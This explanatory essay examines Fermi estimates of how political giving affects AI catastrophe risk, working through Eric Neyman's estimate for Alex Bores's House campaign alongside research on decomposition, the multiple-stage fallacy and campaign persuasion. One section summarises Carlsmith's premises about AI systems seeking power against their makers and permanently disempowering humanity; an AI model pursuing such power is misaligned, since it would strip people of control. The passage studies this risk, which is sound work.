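# How reliable are Fermi estimates of a political action's effect on AI catastrophe?

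## What these estimates are, and one worked from start to finish

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a question that nobody can look up. The estimator splits the question into factors, guesses each one and multiplies the guesses. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for getting usable numbers out of very little data.

Suppose someone thinking of opening a bakery wants to know how many loaves of bread a town of 50,000 people buys in a year. If the average household has 2.5 people, the town has about 20,000 households. If each household buys a loaf and a half a week, the town buys 30,000 loaves a week, or about 1.6 million a year. Everything except the population is a guess. The true figure could easily be 1 million or 2.5 million, but it is very unlikely to be 100,000 or 20 million. That may be precise enough to decide whether the town has room for another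 bakery.

Some donors and advocates who worry about advanced AI apply the same method to the much harder question of how much a campaign gift, an election or a bill lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster caused by AI. They do this mostly because they have nothing better. A randomized trial, the usual way to learn whether a program works, would need several copies of the world. That point comes from *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a guide published in 2026 that the charity evaluator SoGive had commissioned some years earlier. Its author suggests following the path from the money to the outcome and estimating the chance of success at each step, but warns that this means departing from scientific practice and putting numbers on personal beliefs, which other people may have no reason to share.

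### Four terms

The quantity that matters to a donor is the marginal effect, the difference one more dollar, vote or hour makes compared with what would have happened without it. This can be far smaller than it looks. A new bakery might sell 200,000 loaves a year and add almost nothing to the bread the town eats, because most of its customers would have bought a loaf somewhere else. The marginal effect of a dollar also shrinks as a campaign raises more money, because the campaign spends its first dollars on whatever helps most.

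Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $5,000 has an expected value of $5, although no ticket ever pays $5. Political donations are much like the ticket, because nearly all of them don't change who wins, and the case for giving depends on the rare one that does.

A point estimate is a single number with no range, like the loaf and a half above. A 50% interval is a range meant to contain the true value half the time, and a 90% interval is a wider range meant to contain it 90% of the time. The baker might give "one to two loaves" as a 50% interval, and would then expect the true number to fall outside that range about half the time.

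A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a drop in the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% is a drop of one basis point. Estimates of a political action's effect are usually given in basis points, or in dollars per basis point, because the changes are so small.

### The candidate and the post

Alex Bores is a Democrat in the New York state legislature and a former software engineer. He sponsored the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act, one of a handful of American bills aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. After amendments in March 2026, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version requires the largest AI developers to publish and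 follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold in the Act than in the estimates. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A law could greatly reduce the risk of incidents of that size and barely change the risk of extinction, or the reverse, so readers need to know which event a probability refers to.

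On October 20, 2025, Bores announced that he was running for the U.S. House of Representatives in New York's 12th district. It covers the part of Manhattan between roughly 17th and 100th Streets, according to Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. The district is so safely Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary will almost certainly win the seat. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate) that favor the AI industry spent heavily to defeat Bores.

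On the day of the announcement, Eric Neyman (2025) urged readers to give to the campaign in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. Neyman had written about political donations for several years and planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000. Although the post is advocacy, Neyman also asked readers for arguments against donating, saying that people share those less readily, and spelled out the calculation so that others could plug in their own numbers. Few public estimates of this kind are as detailed, so this one is a good example.

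### The chain

A chain is the full list of factors that an estimator multiplies together. Neyman's chain has an election half, which runs from a donation to a changed election result, and a policy half, which runs from that result to a changed risk of catastrophe.

The election half starts from the chance that Bores loses the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, not from his chance of winning, which Neyman put at 20%. Extra votes make a difference only if he would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman put the chance of such a narrow loss at 1.6%, using a simple model of how the candidates might split the vote. Spread evenly over those 1,000 votes, that gives each extra vote about a 1 in 62,500 chance of deciding the election.

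Neyman next put the cost of a vote at $300, triple a rule of thumb for primaries, because the race was expensive and well funded. A thousand votes then cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which is $187,500 per point. Neyman counted money given on launch day as worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a large first-day total helps a candidate win endorsements. That cut the cost to $75,000 per point. Neyman then took 10% off the effect, because a well-funded Bores might provoke a hostile super PAC into spending more. This raised the cost to about $83,000, which Neyman rounded to $85,000. For gifts later in 2025, the multiplier is 2 and the cost is $105,000 per point.

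The policy half rests on four of Neyman's own judgments. Neyman judged an existential catastrophe about 5 percentage points less likely if the federal government handles AI mostly wisely than if it handles AI mostly unwisely. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of the government's actions, weighted by importance, and having Bores there might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman also guessed that about half of Bores's influence would come in other ways, such as through a later job as a cabinet secretary, and so doubled the result.

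| Half | Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Chance that Bores loses the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | 1,000 extra votes add 1.6 points to his chance of winning |
| Election | Cost of one extra vote | $300 | $187,500 per point |
| Election | Extra value of launch-day money | × 2.5 | $75,000 per point |
| Election | Discount for opponents' response | 10% | About $83,000 per point, rounded to $85,000 |
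| Policy | Difference in risk between wise and unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 points | 5% |
| Policy | Congress's share of those decisions | 10% | 0.5% |
| Policy | Improvement in Congress from one member | 2% | 0.01% |
| Policy | Other routes to influence | × 2 | 0.02%, which is 1 in 5,000 or 2 basis points |

The percentages in the policy half measure different things. The 5% is the difference between two probabilities, in percentage points, and the 10% is a share. The 2% only makes sense as a distance, meaning that Bores moves Congress a fiftieth of the way from unwise to wise. The chain doesn't include the overall probability of catastrophe, so someone who thinks the risk is 10% and someone who thinks it is 60% can use the same four factors if they agree on how much the government's choices matter.

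At $85,000 per percentage point, going from certain defeat to certain victory would cost $8.5 million. A victory is worth 2 basis points, so the two estimates together give a cost of $4.25 million per basis point. Neyman said that $8.5 million would not actually win the election. The figure scales up the cost of a small increase in the chance of winning so that donors can compare it with other uses of the money.

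Federal law allowed a single donor to give up to $3,500 for the primary. At $85,000 per percentage point, that gift raises the chance of winning by 0.041 percentage points, which is about a 1 in 2,400 chance of changing the winner. Multiplying that by the 1 in 5,000 gives a reduction in the probability of catastrophe of roughly 8 in 100 million.

Donors still care about a number that small because they multiply it by the number of lives at stake. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, and 8 in 100 million of them is about 650. On this arithmetic the donor saves a life, in expectation, for a little over $5, before counting anyone not yet born. The SoGive guide puts the cheapest way of saving a life today at about $5,000. Either the donation is a remarkable bargain, about a thousand times better than that, or some step in the estimate is wrong, and we can't tell which from the multiplication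 alone.

### What counts as a good price

Neyman mainly compared supporting Bores with other ways of spending $8.5 million on AI safety, and did not work out dollars per basis point. Neyman guessed that the money could launch about ten careers in AI governance, and that these were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress. Two days after Bores announced his run, the California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, announced that he was running for Congress too. Neyman rated a gift to Wiener at about 75% as good as one to Bores. Comparisons like this one are easier to defend than the absolute figure, because a mistake about how much Congress matters would affect both candidates alike.

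A commenter under the post did the division and got $4 million to $5 million per basis point. The commenter thought this looked fantastic compared with a threshold of $100 million per basis point for a "good bet". By that standard, a gift to Bores on launch day was 20 to 25 times as cost-effective as it needed to be.

The $100 million is one commenter's figure, though, and has little support. It most likely comes from a 2021 answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to compare charities by their results. That answer gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based, according to the SoGive guide, on a gut feeling about the available grants. The $100 million end applied only to "resilient" estimates, ones that further research would be unlikely to overturn. In 2022 the same person added that the numbers were off the cuff and worried about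 other people basing large decisions on them. The discussion also used a definition broader than extinction, which covered any outcome that permanently cut the value of the future to less than half of what it could have been.

Other yardsticks vary widely. The guide's author collected figures as high as $70 billion per basis point, and argued that the highest ones estimate what a basis point is worth. A donor choosing between options instead needs to know what the cheapest available basis point costs. The author calculated an ambitious threshold of about $5.4 million per basis point by dividing all the money that existential-risk funders have by all the risk they hope to remove. Neyman's $4.25 million is only slightly below that threshold, and a modest change to any one factor would put it above.

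### Ranges, where there are any

Neyman gave a 50% interval of $40,000 to $170,000 for the launch-day price of a percentage point, about a factor of two either way, but none for the policy half. Neyman treated the two halves as equally important but expected the election half, which Neyman saw as a fairly ordinary statistical problem, to be much more precise. Three weeks later, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the election half in *Epistemic Spot Check*, replacing most of the point estimates with ranges. Dickens found the model reasonable but the uncertainty wider than Neyman had thought, and deferred the policy half.

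Averaging a range of prices can also mislead. Suppose a vote costs either $150 or $600, with equal probability. The average price is $375. But $300,000 buys 2,000 votes at the lower price and 500 at the higher one, an average of 1,250 votes, or $240 per vote. The donor wants to know how many votes the money will buy, so the right quantity to average is effect per dollar. Averaging dollars per effect makes the same gift look worse, and the gap grows with the uncertainty.

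The $4.25 million figure could be off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Neyman allowed for that much error in the cost of a vote alone, and the policy factors have less evidence behind them. The errors may not cancel out, because an advocate is more likely to publish a favorable estimate, so a donor also has to ask which direction the figure is biased in. The estimate is also hard to check. The baker will find out within a few months whether the guess about loaves was good. The 12th district's June 2026 primary provides one real result to compare with the election half of the estimate, but nobody can compare a world in which Congress was 2% better on AI with one in which it wasn't.

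## Choosing the factors to multiply

Neyman could have guessed directly that a seat in Congress for Bores was worth 2 basis points, without using the four policy factors. Splitting the guess lets readers disagree with a specific part of it. Someone who thinks the 10% for Congress is too low can change that number and keep the rest. It is less clear whether splitting also makes the estimate more accurate. Psychologists have tested this, but on questions whose answers can be looked up, such as how much wheat the world grows in a year.

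### Does splitting a question help?

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group guessed directly at quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film that Americans used in 1970, and the other guessed at the parts of each question. Splitting the questions made the estimates more accurate, especially on subjects people knew little about. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic got a similar result in 1988.

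MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalyzed both sets of data to find where the gain came from. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the guess and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect guess scores 1 and a guess of half or double the truth scores 2. On six questions from the 1988 study with very large answers and wide disagreement among the guessers, the typical error ratio was 99 for direct guesses and 3 for guesses made by splitting the question into parts. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, it was 1.8 for direct guesses and 2.3 with splitting, so splitting made the guesses slightly less accurate.

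They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. Each person got either the direct or the split version of the questions.

| Question (US unless stated) | True answer | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, split guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
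| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
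| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the six large quantities into factors reduced the error by a median of about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain as almost twentyfold, which is too high because they subtracted the ratios and took the median of the differences. Only three of the five gains were statistically significant, and splitting made the error on Argentine immigration almost ten times worse. The factors for that estimate included the population of the United States, which the typical person got wrong by a factor of two, and people disagreed about each factor as much as they disagreed about the answer.

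MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting an estimate into parts helps when the quantity is both extreme and very uncertain, and when the parts are easier to guess than the whole. An effect of 8 in 100 million on the probability of catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, although their experiments covered only very large numbers. The election half of the estimate probably meets the condition about the parts, since past primaries have records of turnout and spending. It is much less obvious that the other half does, because guessing how much one member would improve how Congress handles AI may be no easier than guessing the effect on the risk directly.

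The experimenters also wrote the chains themselves, whereas a political estimator has to invent one. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people could learn to build complete and useful chains, but that one wrong fact in a chain could seriously bias the answer. The closest evidence on probabilities is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, which reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities the students built from conditional parts were more accurate than their direct guesses and more consistent on a retest.

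### Missing steps, missing routes and unconditional guesses

A chain can have the wrong structure even if each guess in it is good. Suppose the baker estimates how many loaves the new shop will sell by multiplying the 1.6 million loaves the town buys by the share of households that live nearby. The chain is missing a step, because many of those households will keep buying bread at the supermarket, and this omission makes the estimate higher. It is also missing a route, sales to cafés and schools, which makes the estimate lower.

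A subtler mistake is to guess a factor without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that three things all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

If the baker multiplies the chance that a household tries the shop by the chance that it comes back, the second number has to be the chance for households that have already tried the shop. Those households like fresh bread more than the average household does, so a figure for the whole town would be too low.

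The best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. According to the article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early "free-for-all" through the Iowa and New Hampshire contests to the "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

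By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Prediction markets then implied about a 75% chance that he would win the nomination, while Silver's factors implied 25%. Trump went on to win enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth stage. But dropping that stage raises the original estimate only from 2% to 3%, so most of the error must come from something else.

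An invented example shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose one in five candidates who look like Trump in August has lasting support and a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other four have a 40% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is then exactly 50%, as Silver estimated. But weak candidates drop out faster, so those who remain are increasingly likely to be strong. The chance of passing all six stages is 11%, and a candidate who has passed four has a 72% chance of passing the last two, so 50% is far too low for the last stage.

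Silver published a postmortem in May 2016. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) lists among the postmortem's points that Silver had not built a real statistical model and that the starting probability should have been 10–12%. Morris (2016), a Fortune journalist, reports that Silver still gave Trump 12–13% in early January. Trump's victory doesn't settle whether 2% or 12% was the better number for August, since unlikely things do happen. The 25% for March is easier to fault, because anyone who had watched Trump survive four stages had good reason to put his chance of surviving each of the next two above 50%.

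### The multiple-stage fallacy and its defenders

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, used Silver's estimate to argue against the whole method. He blamed estimators for ignoring the earlier steps when they set each factor and for leaving out alternative routes to the outcome. He also argued that people tend to give middling probabilities to anything they are unsure of, so an estimator can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages. Ten stages at 70% each come to less than 3%, and a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more. Markets in March implied about 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who has read about the dangers of overconfidence would hesitate to write down numbers that high. He advised never reasoning this way.

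Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it later) works, which multiplied the probabilities of a long list of steps. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each probability already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. For example, Kaufman thought it unlikely that revival by computer simulation would be too expensive, because a future that reached that step would have cheap computers. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times and to adjust the probabilities fully, and saw this as a reason to trust such predictions less. An early version of the estimate also had so many categories of "other" failure that they alone added up to 75%.

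Kaufman's best evidence was the conversion funnel, in which an online shop multiplies the share of visitors who look at a product by the share of those who put it in the basket and the share of those who then pay. Such estimates do fairly well, and much better than a single guess at the overall rate. But each rate in a funnel is already conditional on the earlier steps, because the shop measures it on the people who completed the step before. Silver had no group of Trump-like candidates who had survived four stages, and Neyman has no group of former software engineers who entered Congress to work on AI.

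### The opposite error

People who judge a whole plan at once tend to make the reverse mistake. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, which succeed only 48% of the time. Most also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which happens 52% of the time. They overrated the chance that every draw would be red and underrated the chance that at least one would.

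Multiplying corrects the tendency to overrate conjunctions. A campaigner may have a story in which the donation wins the election, the new member writes a law and the law prevents a disaster, and the story can feel likely because no single step seems far-fetched. Putting a number on each step and multiplying shows how much the steps together lower the probability. Yudkowsky's warning is for people who already multiply, and it matters most when success at one step is evidence about the next, or when the event can happen without some of the steps. Neither is true of the marbles, because one red marble is no evidence about the next draw and the event requires all seven draws.

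Adding up routes to impact creates a problem similar to the multiple-stage problem. An advocate who lists ten ways a member of Congress might help and adds a little for each will get a large estimate, just as a skeptic who lists ten obstacles will get a small one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had to deal with both errors in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. "Existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction here, since the permanent disempowerment of humanity would almost certainly count even if people survived.

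| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do | 40% | 21% |
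| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith acknowledged that adding premises can drive the answer down, because people may fail to update on the earlier premises and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, the third premise excludes cases where safe systems are easy to build but a careless company deploys a dangerous one anyway. He therefore called estimates from these premises lower bounds. He still kept the chain, because a direct forecast, or an argument with only one or two premises, can hide how many things have to go wrong together.

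The number of premises is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training. Carlsmith puts a similar requirement inside the first premise. Adding it to his chain as a seventh factor at 70% would count one requirement twice and cut the answer to 3.6%.

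The probabilities guessed for the factors matter at least as much as the choice of factors. By May 2022, about a year after first releasing the report, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Increasing the probabilities of the two 40% premises to 57% each would be enough to produce that change.

### Testing Neyman's chain

The "× 2" in Neyman's policy half covers routes outside Congress. Neyman gave Bores, if elected to the House, a 4% chance of a cabinet-level job, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. (Neyman also gave a 4% chance of the Senate, but that is part of Congress.) The House seat is worth 1 basis point, and the doubling adds another. The three jobs outside Congress have a combined chance of about 6%, so if they supply all of the second basis point, they must be worth an average of 16 basis points each. On Neyman's scale, that means moving the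 entire federal government about 3% of the way from unwise to wise decisions on AI. A president could do that and a commerce secretary perhaps could, but it is hard to see how a governor would.

The chain may leave out other routes. Neyman expected a victory to encourage other legislators to sponsor AI safety bills and to draw more people who worry about AI into politics, but it isn't clear whether the 2%, the doubling or neither includes this. In an April 2026 update, Neyman judged the benefits of a win to be larger than before, because it would make legislators less afraid of Leading the Future, the super PAC attacking Bores, and because the publicity would give Bores more standing among House Democrats and a better chance of higher office. The update has no new figure for the policy half.

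Some of the routes missing from the chain are harmful. Neyman wrote in April that Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores so that other politicians would keep away from AI safety. The chain gives a defeat zero value, but a well-funded and much-publicized defeat could do harm, and in October Neyman thought defeat four times as likely as victory. Donating could also hurt the donor's career, because political donations are public and a record of giving to Democrats might keep someone out of a federal job. Neyman estimated this harm separately and found the donation a close call for a typical AI governance researcher, so for those donors it cancels most of the benefit.

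Leaving out steps has the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. Dickens pointed out that a complete model would need to show how representatives affect which AI safety laws pass, and how those laws reduce the risk. In Neyman's chain, the single figure of 2% has to cover all of that. It also has to allow for the rival who would otherwise hold the seat. If that person would do half as much for AI safety as Bores, the 2% should be halved. The figure must also account for timing, since someone elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027 as one of the most junior members of the House, and some of the important decisions may come before then or soon after. Leaving out the general election does no harm because the district is so safe.

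Neyman's factors may also depend on one another. He wrote that major AI safety legislation could not pass in the current political climate, but that this might change if people became more scared of AI. Congress would then matter more, and so would a member who understood the subject. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, Congress accounts for 2% of the government's important AI decisions and Bores doesn't improve Congress at all, while in the other half Congress accounts for 18% and Bores improves it by 4%. The averages are still 10% and 2%, which multiply to 0.2%. But the average effect is half of 18% × 4%, or 0.36%, so Bores's seat in the House would be worth almost twice the estimate.

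## Estimating the chance that money changes an election

The election half of Neyman's chain could in principle rest on data, since thousands of past primaries have known margins and political scientists have run dozens of experiments on what campaigns get for their money. Neyman instead took the closeness of the race from a simple model, the price of a vote from a rule of thumb, and the adjustments for early money and hostile spending from conversations and guesswork. Some of these numbers fit the evidence well, but there is very little evidence to check the others against.

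### How often a primary is close

Neyman began with a simple model that treated every winning margin between 0 and 30 percentage points as equally likely, because nobody could say eight months before the vote how close the primary would be. A margin under one point then has a 1 in 30 chance. Bores had two serious rivals at the time, the state legislator Micah Lasher and the city council member Erik Bottcher, so in a race that close he has about a 2 in 3 chance of being in the top two and, if he is, an even chance of losing. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores loses by less than one point.

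The second model starts from a guess at each candidate's share of the vote: 35% for Lasher, 25% for Bores, 15% for Bottcher and 25% for everyone else. Neyman then simulated many primaries by drawing random vote shares that add up to 100% from a Dirichlet distribution. The shares average out to the guesses over many draws, and one setting controls how much they vary. Neyman's setting gives Bores's share a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a result of 12% or 38% would not be unusual. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45% of the draws. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes is 1.1 points, which raises the 1.45% to the 1.6% used in the chain.

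More candidates were likely to join. Neyman argued that the effects of this would roughly cancel out, because a larger field makes a close finish between the top two more likely but makes Bores less likely to be one of them.

Both models are guesses about one race, but they can be compared with past results. A volunteer for the Bores campaign, writing shortly before the June 2026 primary, reported that about 2% of open-seat primaries (those with no incumbent running) are decided by 100 votes or fewer. That figure excludes California, Washington and Louisiana, where primaries work differently. Neyman's paper model gives a 90,000-vote primary a 0.4% chance of ending that close, about a fifth of the base rate.

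Most of that gap probably comes from turnout. The 2% covers primaries of all sizes, and a hundred votes are more likely to decide a small one. If turnout halves and the range of likely margins, in percentage points, stays the same, each vote is twice as likely to decide the election. With 17,000 voters, the model in Neyman's paper gives exactly 2%. Dickens found that 17,000 people voted in the 12th district's primary in 2016, 45,000 in 2018, and about 90,000 in each of the next three primaries, and couldn't explain the jump.

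### A floor under the estimate

In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives an argument that limits how much too high a figure like Neyman's could be. It needs only the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, and it assumes that results become less likely the further they are from the most likely one. Ord concludes that unless an election is a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote decides it can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters.

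Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning his race. That 20% covers winning margins from 0 to 100 points, and because Bores is the underdog, a narrow win is at least as likely as a landslide. The chance that he wins by less than one point is therefore at least 0.2%. One vote out of 90,000 is 1/900 of a point, so each vote has at least a 1 in 450,000 chance of changing the winner.

This floor is too low, because nobody expected Bores to win by 80 points. If 30 points is the most he could hope for, the same 20% chance of winning is spread over a smaller range, and the floor rises to 1 in 135,000. Neyman's figure of 1 in 62,500 is about twice that, so if the 20% is right, Neyman overstated the closeness by at most a little more than a factor of two. If Bores had only a 5% chance, the floor would be four times lower, so most of the disagreement about closeness is about whether the candidate was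 a serious contender.

### The same calculation for a president

The calculation has an extra step for a national election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies the chance that a state is necessary for winning the Electoral College by the chance that the state's vote is tied if it is necessary. The second chance should be conditional on the first because a swing state is more likely to be tied in a year when the whole country is evenly split.

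State forecasts based on polls from a week before the 2008 election put the average American voter's chance of deciding who became president at 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. Gelman (2016) put the chance in New Hampshire and Colorado at 1 in a million for the next open presidential race, ten times the 2008 figure, so an estimate for one election is a poor guide to the next, even in the same state.

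By Neyman's numbers, a vote in the 12th district's primary was almost a thousand times as likely to be decisive as the average vote for president in 2008. This explains why a small group of donors might look at primaries first, but it doesn't show that primaries are the better target, because a president matters far more than one member of the House.

Estimates of closeness also change as the vote approaches. By June 2026 the primary had become mostly a contest between Lasher and Bores, and the campaign volunteer thought that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. That is 4 points per 1,000 votes, compared with Neyman's estimate of 1.6 in October. Donors who wait can see which races are close, but the volunteer's figures show that each vote costs more by then.

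### What a vote costs

Neyman admitted having no good source for the estimate that a vote costs $100 in an ordinary primary. The figure is based on the usual cost of primaries and on numbers that experts mention casually, and Neyman checked it with some trusted people. Neyman tripled it for this race because the district's donors are wealthy and television ads are expensive in New York. A quick search suggested that the ads cost ten times as much there as elsewhere, but Neyman counted New York as only twice as expensive, assuming that a sensible campaign would avoid most of the extra cost by advertising in other ways.

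Estimates can also be vague about what "a vote" means. Someone who switches from Lasher to Bores narrows the gap between them by two votes, while someone who votes for Bores instead of staying home narrows it by one. Neyman's $300 is the price of one vote of margin. One of Neyman's footnotes puts the price of winning over a person at $300 to $350, and another implies about $500.

### Experiments on persuasion

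Field experiments suggest that campaign contact persuades few voters in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing experiments. In the typical design, a campaign contacts a random group of voters by mail, by phone, at the door or with ads, and researchers compare their votes with those of a similar group that wasn't contacted. Contact in the last two months of a general election raised support for the candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter persuaded per 800 contacted. The most optimistic reading of the data is one in 175.

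Earlier contact seemed to work better, adding about 2 points when researchers surveyed voters straight away, but the effect had faded in the two studies that checked again later. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with an organization that sends canvassers door to door. Face-to-face conversation is the method most likely to work, but the average effect was again zero. They found exceptions where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to identify the voters who would care.

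The experimenters chose voters at random, and an opponent had no way to respond only to the treated group, so these results can't be due to each side's ads working but cancelling out. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how much an opponent would spend in reply, which needs a separate estimate in Neyman's chain.

Kalla and Broockman think the party label explains most of the pattern. By November most voters have settled on their party's candidate and have already heard the main arguments in the news, so a leaflet adds little. In a Democratic primary every candidate is a Democrat, so voters need some other reason to choose between them. That makes persuasion more plausible in the race Neyman was estimating.

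The data on primaries are thin, though. Seven estimates average 4.51 points, with an interval from −1.40 to 10.42. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear and significant, but that interval includes zero. The largest estimate, for in-person visits by the candidate, is 42 points, with an interval from 5 to 80. The two most precise estimates are much smaller, at 0.4 points for automated phone calls and 1.4 points for mail. The evidence that campaigns can persuade people when there is no party label is stronger for ballot measures, where 23 estimates average 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03.

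Suppose a campaign spends $3 on mailings for each voter it wants to reach. If 1.4% of them change their vote, as in the primary experiment, each vote costs about $210. If only 0.13% do, as in general elections, each vote costs about $2,300. The $3 is invented, but the ratio between the two costs doesn't depend on it. Neyman's guesses are $300 for the Bores primary and $2,500 for a general election that could go either way, which is a similar gap. This somewhat supports Neyman's view that primaries are much cheaper to influence, although the primary figure comes from one mail experiment.

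### Television and online ads

Research on television ads points to a much lower cost per vote in general elections. Political scientists compared the number of ads aired with the results of more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including in pairs of neighboring counties that see different ads because they are in different television markets. An advantage of 100 airings was worth about 0.02 percentage points of the vote in a presidential race and 0.08 to 0.09 points in a House race. The researchers estimated that a vote cost about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor.

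The $200 is about a twelfth of Neyman's $2,500 for a close House race, so at least one of these figures is badly off or doesn't carry over. The comparison of counties wasn't a randomized experiment, and the price holds only if each further ad works as well as the last. The researchers saw little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes. They explain the larger effects in races for lower offices by voters knowing less about those candidates. In national surveys, nearly half of respondents couldn't place their House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. A primary between several little-known Democrats is a more extreme case, which suggests that votes there should also be cheap.

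The biggest collection of experiments on ads comes from Swayable, a company that campaigns pay to test their videos before airing them. Political scientists analyzed its whole archive for the *American Political Science Review* in 2024, so campaigns couldn't leave out ads that failed. The archive covers 617 ads in 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, all for Democrats or against Republicans. People online watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

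The average ad raised that rating by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in 2018 races below the presidency, 1.2 points in the same kinds of races in 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These numbers can't be used directly in a Fermi estimate, because people answered right after watching a video they had agreed to watch, and most of the races were general elections. The researchers expected much smaller effects in real campaigns and used the $200 per vote from the television research in their own calculations.

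The archive is more useful for showing how much ads differ. The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation better than average persuades about three times as many people as an ad one standard deviation worse. Features such as tone, messenger and emotional appeal that predicted persuasive ads in one election mostly failed to do so in the next. The researchers calculated that a campaign should spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing. A donor in October 2025 couldn't know whether the Bores campaign would test its ads or how persuasive they would be. So even knowing the exact average cost of a vote would leave a lot of uncertainty about this campaign.

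### Two figures from 2026

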